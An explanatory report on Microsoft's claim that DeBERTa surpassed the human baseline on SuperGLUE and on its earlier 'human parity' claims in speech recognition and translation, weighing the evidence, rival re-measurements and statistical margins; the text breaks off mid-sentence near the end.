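# Microsoft's claim that DeBERTa surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and its earlier "human parity" claims

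## What did Microsoft announce in January 2021?

On 6 January 2021 Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had scored higher than people on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English language understanding. A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9, and an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, scored 90.3. The human baseline, the score the benchmark's creators report for people, was 89.8.

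Microsoft (2021) made the claim on its research blog, in a post titled *Microsoft DeBERTa surpasses human performance on the SuperGLUE benchmark*. The four researchers who built the model, He, Liu and colleagues (2020), give the technical detail in *DeBERTa*, a paper they later revised to include the new scores. They had released a smaller DeBERTa in June 2020, and the January announcement concerned a much larger version.

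### The SuperGLUE benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare systems by score. SuperGLUE's predecessor, GLUE, came out in 2018 with nine tasks and was useful for little more than a year. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored 80.2. By early July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special training. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded in *SuperGLUE* (2019) that GLUE could no longer measure progress, and they built a harder replacement.

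Wang and colleagues asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. After a first screening, they tried the remaining tasks on a BERT-based system and on people, then dropped those that people could not do without extensive training and those that BERT already did well. By design, then, SuperGLUE consisted of tasks on which people did better than the machines of 2019. Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, and they excluded anything that required specialist knowledge, such as medical notes.

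| Task | What a system has to do | Example | Labelled training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a Google user's yes/no question from a Wikipedia passage | Is Barq's root beer a Pepsi product? (No) | 9,427 |
| CB | Judge whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open | Someone asks whether "we" are setting a trend. Are they? (Unknown) | 250 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier of two causes or effects | A body casts a shadow: was the sun rising, or had someone cut the grass? (The sun) | 400 |
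| MultiRC | Mark each suggested answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false | Did Susan's sick friend recover? | 5,100 |
| ReCoRD | Supply the name missing from a statement about a news article | A CNN report on Puerto Rico's statehood vote | about 101,000 |
| RTE | Decide whether one statement follows from another text | Christopher Reeve's widow has died. Does it follow that he had an accident? (No) | 2,500 |
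| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two places | "Board" in "room and board" and in boards nailed over a window (No) | 6,000 |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | Mark lies to Pete, who prints the lies. Is Pete the "he" who should have been more truthful? (No) | 554 |

Microsoft illustrated the benchmark with a question from COPA. The premise is "the child became immune to the disease", and the system must choose the cause from two candidates, "he avoided exposure to the disease" and "he received the vaccine for the disease". Only the vaccine produces immunity, and a system needs some equivalent of that knowledge to do better than chance. Matching words doesn't help, because both candidates repeat "the disease" from the premise, and both are sensible ways to stay healthy.

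The overall score is a macro-average, the plain mean of the eight task scores:

$$\text{SuperGLUE score} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t=1}^{8} s_t$$

Three of the tasks (CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD) have two measures each, which the benchmark's software first averages into one score per task. Wang and colleagues weighted all tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. WSC, with 146 test examples, therefore counts as much as ReCoRD, with about 10,000, and a gain of one point on any task raises the total by an eighth of a point. A system can also pass the human average while scoring below people on some tasks, as the AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, noted about DeBERTa.

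The strongest baseline that Wang and colleagues tested in 2019 was BERT with additional training on related datasets. Its scores on the eight tasks, in the order of the table, were 79.0, 87.6, 73.8, 47.1, 71.7, 79.0, 69.5 and 64.3, for a mean of 71.5. The human baseline, which rests on samples of annotators, was 89.8. Wang and colleagues called this a "nearly 20 point gap" and expected it to be hard to close, but researchers closed it in about a year and a half.

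### How DeBERTa works

DeBERTa is short for "Decoding-enhanced BERT with disentangled attention". Like BERT, it is a Transformer, a neural network that processes the words of a text in parallel and calculates an attention weight for each pair of words, which sets how much one word affects the processing of the other. It is first pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned on labelled examples of one task.

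Pretraining is a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and replaces most of them with a blank. It then adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to make the original tokens as probable as possible given the damaged text:

$$\text{choose } \theta \text{ to maximize } \sum_{k \in M} \log P_{\theta}(w_k \mid D)$$

Here $M$ is the set of positions chosen for prediction, $w_k$ is the original token at position $k$, $D$ is the damaged text, and $P_{\theta}$ is the probability that the network gives to the original token. The original text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label the data.

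All this DeBERTa shares with BERT. The first change concerns word order. BERT adds a vector (a list of numbers) for a word's position to the vector for its content and passes on the sum, so the same word enters the network as different numbers in different places. In slides for the ICLR conference, He, Liu and colleagues illustrated the problem with two sentences, one that begins with "deep learning" and one that ends with it. DeBERTa keeps the two kinds of information apart. The token at position $i$ has a content vector $H_i$ and a vector $P_{i|j}$ for its position relative to another token $j$. Multiplying out the pairs gives four terms, of which DeBERTa uses three:

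$$A_{i,j} = \underbrace{H_i H_j^{\top}}_{\text{content-to-content}} + \underbrace{H_i P_{j|i}^{\top}}_{\text{content-to-position}} + \underbrace{P_{i|j} H_j^{\top}}_{\text{position-to-content}}$$

Suppose "deep" is token $i$ and "learning" is token $j$. The content-to-content term measures how strongly the two words go together, regardless of position. The content-to-position term links the word "deep" with the position one step to its right, whatever word is there. The position-to-content term links the position one step to the left of "learning" with the word "learning". The sum can be high when the words are neighbours and lower when they are far apart. Pengcheng He and colleagues left out the fourth term, position-to-position, because it adds little when positions are relative.

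In the working version, learned matrices first transform each vector. The program then divides the sum by $\sqrt{3d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, to keep training stable. A function called softmax converts the results into weights that add up to 1.

Earlier methods with relative positions had used only the first two terms. To test whether the third helped, He and colleagues trained small versions of DeBERTa, each with one component missing. On RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools, the full small model scored 71.7%. The versions missing one of the two mixed terms scored 69.3% and 69.6%.

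Relative positions alone are sometimes not enough to predict a missing word. In the sentence "a new store opened beside the new mall", if "store" and "mall" are the blanks, each follows "new" at the same distance, yet only "store" is the subject of the sentence. Absolute position, a word's place counted from the start, helps to distinguish them. BERT adds this information at the input, whereas DeBERTa adds it after all the Transformer layers, just before the final softmax that predicts the missing word. He and colleagues call this part of DeBERTa the enhanced mask decoder. They conjecture that BERT's early use of absolute positions interferes with learning relative ones. Without the decoder, the small model's score on RACE fell to 70.3%.

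The last technique is used during fine-tuning. He and colleagues fine-tuned the network separately for each task, searching for good settings each time, so the eight tests were not all answered with the same set of parameters. "Single model" means that they did not pool the predictions of several models, as they did for the ensemble.

During fine-tuning, He and colleagues also used a form of adversarial training. They made small changes to the vectors that represent the input words and trained the network to give the same output as before, which discourages answers that depend on tiny details of the input. These vectors vary in size from word to word, and the variation grows in larger models, where it makes training unstable. They therefore normalized the vectors to a common scale before changing them, a method they called Scale-invariant Fine-Tuning, or SiFT. With SiFT, the largest model's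 average score on GLUE's development set, a portion of the data kept for checking, rose from 91.17 to 91.93.

The DeBERTa model in the announcement has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Pretraining on about 160 gigabytes of text took 30 days on 16 Nvidia DGX-2 machines. Google's T5, which had scored 89.3 on SuperGLUE, has 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many. Microsoft emphasized this difference and described DeBERTa as far more energy-efficient to train and maintain, but gave no energy figures. The size comparison is better supported, since the smaller DeBERTa scored slightly higher than T5 on the same test.

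### The order of events on the leaderboard

He and colleagues report that the single model passed the human baseline on 29 December 2020, scoring 89.9 against 89.8. The news log of the *DeBERTa* code repository has an entry for the same day announcing that the model had overtaken both T5 and human performance. A Google system entered as "T5 + Meena" reached 90.2 on 5 January 2021, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. The DeBERTa ensemble ranked first with 90.3 on 6 January, the day of Microsoft's post. Its advantage over the single model came from CB, COPA and WiC; their scores on the other five tasks were identical.

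Windows Central, which did not discuss Microsoft's single model, credited Google with being first to beat the baseline. That is right only if one compares T5 + Meena with Microsoft's ensemble and ignores the single model's result from a week earlier. The December date for that result comes only from Microsoft's researchers, but they recorded it in two places. Microsoft's own "first" is defensible on this evidence, since the company used the word for the single model and claimed only the top place for the ensemble.

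When VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* appeared on the day of the post, Google had not yet explained how its system worked, so outsiders could not compare the two methods. In September 2021, *Towards Zero-Label Language Learning* reported a score of 90.4, above the earlier 90.3, for a system built on T5. The paper presents this as part of "the first super-human SuperGLUE scores", which is hard to reconcile with the results of the previous winter.

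### The wording of the announcement

Microsoft claimed in the title of its post that DeBERTa surpassed "human performance" on the benchmark. In the body, it specified that the single model did so "in terms of macro-average score" and gave both scores. It also used "human performance" and "the human baseline" interchangeably. "Human baseline" is the safer term, because the human score of 89.8 is an estimate from particular annotators on particular tasks.

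Microsoft wrote that the ensemble beat the baseline "by a decent margin", which was half a point on a 100-point scale. For the single model, which led by a tenth of a point, the company claimed a "first time" but not a "decent margin". Combining the two phrases overstates what Microsoft claimed for either result.

Microsoft's most ambitious claim, near the end of the post, is that the result "marks an important milestone toward general AI". Microsoft did not define general AI or explain how a score on eight English tests measures progress toward it, and in the next sentence it denied that the model has human-level intelligence in language. Microsoft last edited the post on 26 February 2021, but VentureBeat quoted the "milestone" phrase on the day of publication, so it was part of the original announcement.

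Microsoft also announced in the post that it was building DeBERTa into the next version of its Turing language model, Turing NLRv4. It said its Turing models supported products including Bing, Office, Dynamics and Azure Cognitive Services, and were meant to benefit "hundreds of millions of users". It promised to make the 1.5-billion-parameter model public, and the researchers released it with its code on 3 February 2021, which allowed outsiders to examine the single model.

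Microsoft did not use the phrase "human parity" in the post, though it had applied it to its speech recognition in 2016 and its Chinese-English translation in 2018. Parity means equalling people, not surpassing them, and the company kept to "surpasses" when it listed the result in the timeline of its *AI at Scale* programme. In *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining*, a later post about a successor model, T-NLRv5, Microsoft claimed "human parity" on two individual tasks from the older GLUE benchmark and wrote of "further surpassing human performance" on the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards.

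## What did Microsoft mean by "human parity" in speech and translation, and did those claims hold?

Microsoft defined "human parity" differently for speech recognition and translation. Its October 2016 speech recognition claim meant that a machine made no more transcription errors than professional transcribers. Its March 2018 translation claim meant that raters' scores for a machine and for human translators did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Both claims were true of the comparisons Microsoft set up. Researchers who had people transcribe more carefully, or who let raters read whole articles, found that people were still ahead.

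### The speech claim of 2016

Speech researchers measure accuracy by word error rate. A scoring program lines up a transcript with a reference transcript and counts the words that are wrong ($S$, for substitutions), missing ($D$, deletions) and added ($I$, insertions). It then divides the total by $N$, the number of words in the reference:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a speaker says "and it was a long drive" and the transcript reads "it is a long drive". One of the six words is missing and another is wrong, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%. All words count equally, so a dropped "and" raises the rate as much as a misheard name.

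The test consisted of recorded telephone calls that NIST, the US standards agency, had used in an evaluation in 2000. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Each part has about 21,000 words.

For years researchers had cited a human error rate of 4% on this kind of speech, but the figure came from a "personal communication" without supporting data. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured the rate themselves in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Microsoft already sent recordings every week to a large commercial vendor, where one person transcribed the audio from scratch and a second listened again and corrected the text. One week the researchers added the test calls to the batch without comment, to measure how often professionals made errors in their ordinary work.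 The transcribers heard the same short segments as the machine, from one side of the call at a time. This made the voices easier to separate, but the transcribers could not hear the other half of the conversation.

The transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.1% for Microsoft's system. On Switchboard, the system made about a dozen fewer errors than the people did, a difference too small to show in the rounded rates. A later version of the results puts the system at 5.8% and 11.0%. "We've reached human parity," Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist, said in Microsoft's announcement.

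The CallHome totals are close, but the types of error differ. The transcribers left out 6.5% of the words and got 4.1% wrong, while the machine left out 3.3% and got 6.5% wrong. Xiong and colleagues suggested that people may prefer to omit words they are unsure of, or that professional transcribers have to work fast. If haste was the reason, more careful transcribers should do much better on CallHome.

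### IBM's re-measurement

IBM competed with Microsoft on the same test, and its researchers thought 5.9% was a high error rate for people. They commissioned new transcripts from Appen, a transcription company, for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three people transcribed the calls independently, and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked their work. All were native speakers of US English with good records on earlier projects, and they studied the reference transcripts' conventions beforehand. The first pass took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings.

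| Word error rate (%) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribers, as Microsoft measured them (2016) | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system (2016) | 5.9 | 11.1 |
| Best transcriber, as IBM measured (2017) | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's system (2017) | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| Microsoft's system (August 2017) | 5.1 | not in the announcement |

On CallHome, IBM's best transcriber made about 40% fewer errors than Microsoft's. Saon and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to omissions, and the counts support this. Microsoft's transcribers dropped "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 for IBM's best. Microsoft's 11.3% human error rate therefore reflects how its transcription vendor worked on that occasion more than what people can hear.

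IBM had an interest in questioning a rival's milestone, but its figures also showed that its own system, the most accurate yet reported, fell short of parity. Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

Two members of the Microsoft team replied in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017). They pointed out that IBM's vendor knew about the experiment and that its transcribers apparently had access to entire conversations. IBM had also picked its best transcriber by scores on the test itself, which makes human performance look better. That selection explains only a little of the gap between the two companies' human error rates, since the other two transcribers' error rates after checking were 5.6% and 5.2% on Switchboard and 7.8% and 7.6% on CallHome, all lower than Microsoft's human figures.

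Stolcke and Droppo accepted that IBM had tried more thoroughly to find the limits of human accuracy. They wrote that their own aim had been to set a benchmark for industry-standard transcripts, and they called the human error rate "a moving target" because it would presumably fall again with more transcribers, or if transcribers could confer. They also reported no statistically significant differences between Microsoft's system and its transcribers, so the 2016 result was a tie with people doing routine commercial transcription.

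Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the recordings used to train the systems, so a machine might do well by having learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this on Microsoft's system. Its average error rate was 5.9% for the familiar speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones. Human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed nearly the same gap, 6.0% against 7.7%, so the four new speakers were harder to transcribe. Four speakers is a small sample, but the comparison with people makes the objection much weaker.

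In August 2017 Microsoft announced that an improved system had reached a 5.1% word error rate on Switchboard. The system used the whole history of a conversation to predict what was likely to come next. Microsoft adopted IBM's stricter number as the "human parity word error rate," in effect conceding that its first target had been too easy. The announcement did not mention CallHome, where IBM's best transcriber had been far more accurate than either company's system.

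Microsoft acknowledged the limits of these results. In the 2016 announcement, under the heading "Parity, not perfection", it said the machine still misheard words, as people do. Geoffrey Zweig, who managed the speech group, said work remained on noisy places such as parties and cars, on telling several speakers apart, and on voices of different ages and accents. In the 2017 post, Microsoft added distant microphones and languages with little training data to the list. It distinguished transcribing words from understanding them in both posts, and Zweig called understanding "the next frontier". Yet Microsoft opened the 2016 announcement by claiming to match people at recognizing conversational speech, without mentioning a particular test.

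### The translation claim of 2018

Translation is harder to score because good translators often render the same sentence differently, so counting departures from a reference translation would penalize good translations. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, therefore asked people to rate translations. Unlike the speech team, they also defined parity formally: a machine achieves it on a test set if the quality scores people give its translations show no statistically significant difference from those they give the corresponding human translations.

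Under this definition, parity means failing to find a difference, which is weaker than showing that two things are equal. A small test, or one with careless raters, makes a real difference harder to detect and parity easier to reach. Hassan and colleagues guarded against this by running repeated rounds of rating and including deliberately spoiled translations to catch inattentive raters. They also stated that parity did not mean the machine outperformed people or made no errors.

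The test set was newstest2017, with 2,001 sentences of news, which the organizers of an annual machine translation conference, WMT, had prepared for a competition. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. (In its announcement Microsoft called these raters "bilingual language consultants".) Some people are more generous than others, so the researchers converted each rating $r$ into a standardized score:

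$$z = \frac{r - m_a}{s_a}$$

Here $m_a$ is the average of annotator $a$'s ratings and $s_a$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. A score of 0 is average for that annotator, and a positive score is better than average.

The main result came from three rounds of ratings on one sample of sentences. Microsoft's best system had an average rating of 69.0 and a standardized score of 0.237. Human translators, whom Microsoft had hired through a vendor and told not to use online translation tools, scored 68.5 and 0.220. The difference was not statistically significant, so the system had reached parity by Microsoft's definition. Google Translate, as of October 2017, had an average rating of 54.1.

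Hassan and colleagues also ran one round on each of three other samples. In all three, the human translation scored higher than every Microsoft system, with average ratings of 68.6 against 68.2 for the best system, 67.4 against 65.3, and 66.6 against 65.2. None of these differences was significant on its own, and parity held each time, but all three favored the human translation.

Microsoft worded its public claim fairly carefully, saying its researchers "believe" they had built the first system to translate "sentences of news articles" from Chinese to English as well as a person. Arul Menezes, a research manager on the project, described the conditions as a "best-case situation", with plentiful data and everyday vocabulary. Hassan and colleagues did not claim that the result would hold for other languages or subjects. They also released their translations and all the ratings so that others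 could check the claim, and two groups did within months.

### Whole articles instead of single sentences

The crowd workers had rated sentences one at a time, in random order. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that this hid some of the machine's mistakes. They had professional translators compare Microsoft's human and machine translations side by side, without telling them which was which. Four raters judged adequacy, meaning how well the English expressed the Chinese, and four judged fluency from the English alone. Each rater compared some single sentences and some complete articles, choosing the better version or declaring a tie.

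On adequacy, the raters preferred the machine for 50% of single sentences and the human for 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. But for complete articles, they preferred the human translation in 52% of cases and the machine in 37%, a statistically significant difference. On fluency, they preferred the human translation for both sentences and articles, and they chose the machine less often for articles (22%) than for single sentences (32%).

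A six-sentence article about a Chinese app shows why context matters. The human translator consistently rendered the app's name as "WeChat Move the Car", while Microsoft's system translated it variously as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of the system's sentences has little reason to object, but someone reading the whole article would be confused. The system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep names consistent.

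The sentence-level result partly supports Microsoft's claim. Even professional translators, using a different rating method, could not reliably tell the human version from the machine's on adequacy when they saw isolated sentences. Läubli and colleagues said that their study was not a direct replication and did not imply an error by Microsoft. It does show that the claim cannot be extended from sentences to whole articles, which is how people read news.

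### Where the Chinese came from, and who judged

The second group, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), reported in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that only half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test set were originally written in Chinese. The WMT organizers had taken the other half from English news and had it translated into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating those sentences back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the group expected it to be easier for a machine to translate. By one measure, the vocabulary of the originally Chinese half was 13% more varied.

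They asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. The raters worked through 49 articles in order, with the previous and next sentences in view. A method called TrueSkill then turned 6,675 pairwise comparisons into one score per translation, where higher is better:

| Sentences and raters | Human translation | Microsoft's system | Significant difference? |
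|---|---|---|---|
| Originally English, all raters | 0.772 | 1.059 | No |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.939 | 1.199 | Yes, human better |
| Originally Chinese, professional translators | 2.247 | 1.197 | Yes, human better |
| Originally Chinese, non-professionals | 1.324 | 0.940 | No |

The human advantage depended on both the text and the judges. It was largest when professionals judged translations of texts originally written in Chinese, which is also the comparison closest to the ordinary meaning of "as good as a professional translator". There were only two professionals and three other raters, so the exact gaps deserve little weight.

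Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the ratings that Microsoft had released, using a statistical model that allowed for sentence length and differences between raters. For sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation came out about 5 points higher on the 100-point scale, and the difference was significant when they analysed those sentences alone. This is the most damaging evidence against the claim, because it comes from Microsoft's own crowd workers rating single sentences. Their analysis differed from Microsoft's, but the system did not meet the company's definition of parity on the half of the test that was originally written in Chinese.

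Toral and colleagues also found grammatical errors and mistranslations in the human translations, such as "Take a look of the astounding architecture". They suspected that the translators were inexperienced or had lightly corrected machine output. If they were right, Microsoft's system had matched weak translations, at least on some sentences.

The two groups later collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). A single annotator, one of the researchers, counted errors in 150 sentences without knowing whether each translation came from the machine or the human translator. The annotator found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences and in 81 of the human translator's. The machine chose more wrong words and put more words in the wrong order.

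They also ordered a second professional translation, which the vendor edited heavily to make it read well. Raters who compared complete articles for adequacy preferred this version to the machine's by 50% to 41%, which is not a significant difference. Yet they preferred the first human translation to the second by 64% to 27%. Whether a machine has reached "human parity" can therefore depend on which human translation it is compared with.

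Läubli and colleagues attributed the parity finding to weaknesses in the evaluation. They did not fault Microsoft, whose team had followed the best methods then in use. WMT changed its rules in 2019 to use only original source texts and give raters access to the surrounding document. Under the new rules, human translators beat an English-to-Czech system that had outscored them the year before.

Toral and colleagues thanked Hany Hassan, lead author on Microsoft's paper, for "valuable comments" on theirs, but did not say whether he agreed with it. All these studies concern a 2018 system that translated one sentence at a time. Language models in 2026 can take in a whole article before translating it, so the earlier results do not show how machines compare with professional translators today.

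### How the claims became a series

Microsoft also claimed human-level results in reading comprehension in 2018, conversational question answering and the GLUE benchmark in 2019, and image captioning in 2020. In a late 2020 post about XYZ-code, its plan for combining different languages and kinds of data in AI systems, the company listed the speech and translation results under "human performance", though it had announced both as "human parity". It was using the two phrases interchangeably, so the wording of the DeBERTa announcement a few months later, "surpasses human performance", does not mark a different kind of claim.

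Microsoft does not appear to have applied "human parity" to DeBERTa's SuperGLUE score. It kept using the phrase for other results, including T-NLRv5's scores on two GLUE tasks and, in December 2021, the scores of KEAR, a system for answering commonsense questions.

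## Does a score of 89.9 against 89.8 show that the model beat people?

No, the single DeBERTa model had the higher average, but the human score is too imprecise to show which was better. If the people who took the BoolQ test had answered one more question out of 100 correctly, the human average would have been higher. The model also trailed people on five of the eight tasks, and its lead depends on MultiRC, a reading test on which people and the model answered different sets of questions. The scores do support the weaker claim that DeBERTa roughly matched this human baseline.

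### How researchers measured people

Wang and colleagues measured human performance on four tasks themselves and took the human scores for the other four from earlier papers. For BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. Each worker practised on up to 30 examples and could check every answer against the correct one. Those who finished at least five examples and scored at or above the median moved on to the test. Five workers then answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human one.

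The other scores came from researchers who used different methods. Nangia and Bowman (*Human vs. Muppet*, 2019) tested people on RTE for the older GLUE benchmark, with 20 practice examples and a majority vote of five. They called their estimate conservative because non-experts had to learn each task from brief instructions. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (*WiC*, 2018) gave four annotators 100 WiC questions each and averaged their individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. The MultiRC score comes from Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (*Looking Beyond the Surface*, 2018), who averaged the decisions of four native English speakers. The ReCoRD score comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*ReCoRD*, 2018), who paid crowdworkers an average of $3.60 an hour.

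In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) collected these differences and argued that they make the comparison unfair to people.

| Task | Test questions people answered | Test questions the model answered | Human scoring | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| CB | 100 | 250 | Majority of five | $23.75 |
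| COPA | 100 | 500 | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| WSC | 146 | 146 | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | Majority of five | $17 |
| WiC | 300 to 350 | 1,400 | Average of four individuals | Undeclared |
| MultiRC | Part of the test set | Full test set | Average of four people's decisions | Undeclared |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 10,000 | Crowdworkers' answers | $3.60 |

Tedeschi and colleagues count 300 WiC questions, but four sets of 100 with a single overlap of 50 make 350. They also list MultiRC as a test that people took in full, but Wang and colleagues state in a note to their results that the human score comes from a smaller version of the test set. The DeBERTa paper reprints the score without that note.

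Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some of the weaker human scores, particularly on ReCoRD. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the way ReCoRD's questions were selected favoured people. Zhang and colleagues removed every question that a 2018 reading system could answer, then kept a question for the test set only if two workers had already answered it correctly. DeBERTa still scored 2.8 points higher than people on the remaining questions, which makes ReCoRD one of its more convincing wins.

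### The scores task by task

The table below uses the task scores that He and colleagues published. Where a task has two measures, they are averaged first, as on the leaderboard.

| Task | People | DeBERTa, single model | DeBERTa, ensemble | Single model minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CB | 97.35 | 96.05 | 96.65 | −1.3 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 96.8 | 98.4 | −3.2 |
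| MultiRC | 66.85 | 75.95 | 75.95 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 76.4 | 77.5 | −3.6 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| **Average of eight** | **89.788** | **89.875** | **90.288** | **+0.088** |
| Average without MultiRC | 93.1 | 91.9 | 92.3 | −1.2 |

The eight differences add up to 0.7, and dividing by eight gives the lead:

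$$\frac{1.4 - 1.3 - 3.2 + 9.1 + 2.8 - 0.4 - 3.6 - 4.1}{8} = \frac{0.7}{8} \approx 0.09$$

Rounding makes the gap look like a tenth of a point. People would have tied the model if they had scored 0.7 points higher on any one task. On BoolQ, where people answered 100 questions, one more correct answer would have added a full point to their score on that task.

MultiRC alone adds 1.1 points to the model's lead. Without it, people are ahead of the single model by 1.2 points and of the ensemble by 0.7. Dropping the model's best task is a harsh test, and MultiRC is a legitimate part of the benchmark, but the human score is harder to interpret on MultiRC than on any other task.

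### Why people scored so low on MultiRC

Each MultiRC question has several suggested answers, typically five, and any number of them can be right. One of the two measures, F1, summarizes how well the test-taker sorts right answers from wrong ones across the whole test. People scored 81.8 and DeBERTa 88.2. The other measure, exact match, gives credit for a question only if the test-taker marks every suggested answer correctly. People scored 51.9 on this measure and DeBERTa 63.7.

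Under exact match, small lapses lower the score sharply. Someone who judges each suggested answer correctly 88% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all five right on only 53% of questions ($0.88^5 \approx 0.53$). If SuperGLUE dropped exact match and counted only F1 on MultiRC, people would beat the single model by a quarter of a point, though the ensemble would stay narrowly ahead.

Some of the official answers are also wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues found a question about the causes of motion where "Mass of the object" is marked true and "The object's mass" false. In another, about an art collector's age at death, the passage gives 81, but the answer key accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" and rejects "81". Someone who understands the passage can get an exact match on such a question only by mistake.

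Errors like these limit the scores of both models and people, so they do not alone explain why a model would score higher. Tedeschi and colleagues argue that a model can also learn accidental patterns shared by the training and test questions, which people have no chance to learn. They inspected the questions by hand and gave examples but no error rate, so the effect on DeBERTa's nine-point lead is unknown.

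An experiment by Nangia and Bowman makes the general idea more credible. One GLUE task is to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. BERT scored 89.3% after fine-tuning on 364,000 labelled pairs, while people scored 80.4%. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on only 1,000 pairs, its score fell to 77.8%, below the human score. They found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official answers, and concluded that the large training set had given BERT an advantage in learning what the labels meant.

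### Disputed answers on other tasks

The problem also appears in BoolQ. One question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, although the passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo".

On WiC, the word-sense task, the answers depend on how dictionaries divide up meanings. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados did not show their annotators any definitions, and wrote that doing so would have raised the human score substantially. Tedeschi and colleagues gave six WiC questions to 25 attendees at a language technology conference. One pair was "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" and "A dedicated line". Fourteen people said that "line" had different senses and eleven said it had the same sense. The official answer is that the sense is the same, so the majority's answer would have been marked wrong.

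When Nangia and Bowman kept only the GLUE questions on which all five annotators agreed, the average human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. This suggests that unclear questions had hidden part of the human lead. However, choosing questions on which people agree is likely to favour people, and BERT was much weaker than DeBERTa. The experiment is a reason to distrust a tiny machine lead, but it does not show what the SuperGLUE scores would be with a clean answer key.

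### How much the human score could vary by chance

Even with perfect questions, people's score on 100 of them would change somewhat if they had answered a different 100. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a proportion $p$ of correct answers on $n$ questions, it is:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

People scored 89% on a sample of 100 BoolQ questions, so the standard error is 3.1 points. BoolQ makes up an eighth of the SuperGLUE score, so an error of that size on BoolQ alone shifts the human average by about 0.4 points, more than four times the single model's lead.

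The same formula gives about 1.1 points for RTE and 2.1 for WiC. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{\sqrt{3.1^2 + 1.1^2 + 2.1^2}}{8} \approx 0.5$$

This is a rough minimum because it leaves out the other five tasks and the luck of which workers signed up. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors to call it statistically significant. The ensemble's lead, described as a "decent margin", was also 0.5 points, so it falls short of that threshold too.

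Chance could also have raised the human score. People got all 100 COPA questions right, but a panel that averages 97% on such questions would do that about 5% of the time. If their true accuracy were 97%, the human average would drop to 89.4 and DeBERTa's lead would grow. People answered the whole WSC test, but it has only 146 questions, so each is worth 0.086 points of the overall score. DeBERTa got six wrong, and one more mistake would have erased almost its entire lead.

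In 2018, Microsoft's translation researchers defined human parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between human and machine scores. Hassan and colleagues proposed checking for one with a paired test, which compares the two sets of scores on the same items. That test can't be run on the published SuperGLUE totals, because it requires people's answers to individual questions. But with a lead of 0.09 and a standard error of at least 0.5, the single model's result would almost certainly count as parity under the 2018 definition. By saying that DeBERTa "surpasses" human performance, Microsoft made a stronger claim than it had for translation, with weaker statistical support.

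### The case for the model

Some features of the baseline made it hard to beat. On five of the eight tasks, DeBERTa's opponent was a panel of five people, and voting removes many individual mistakes. If each person is right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability:

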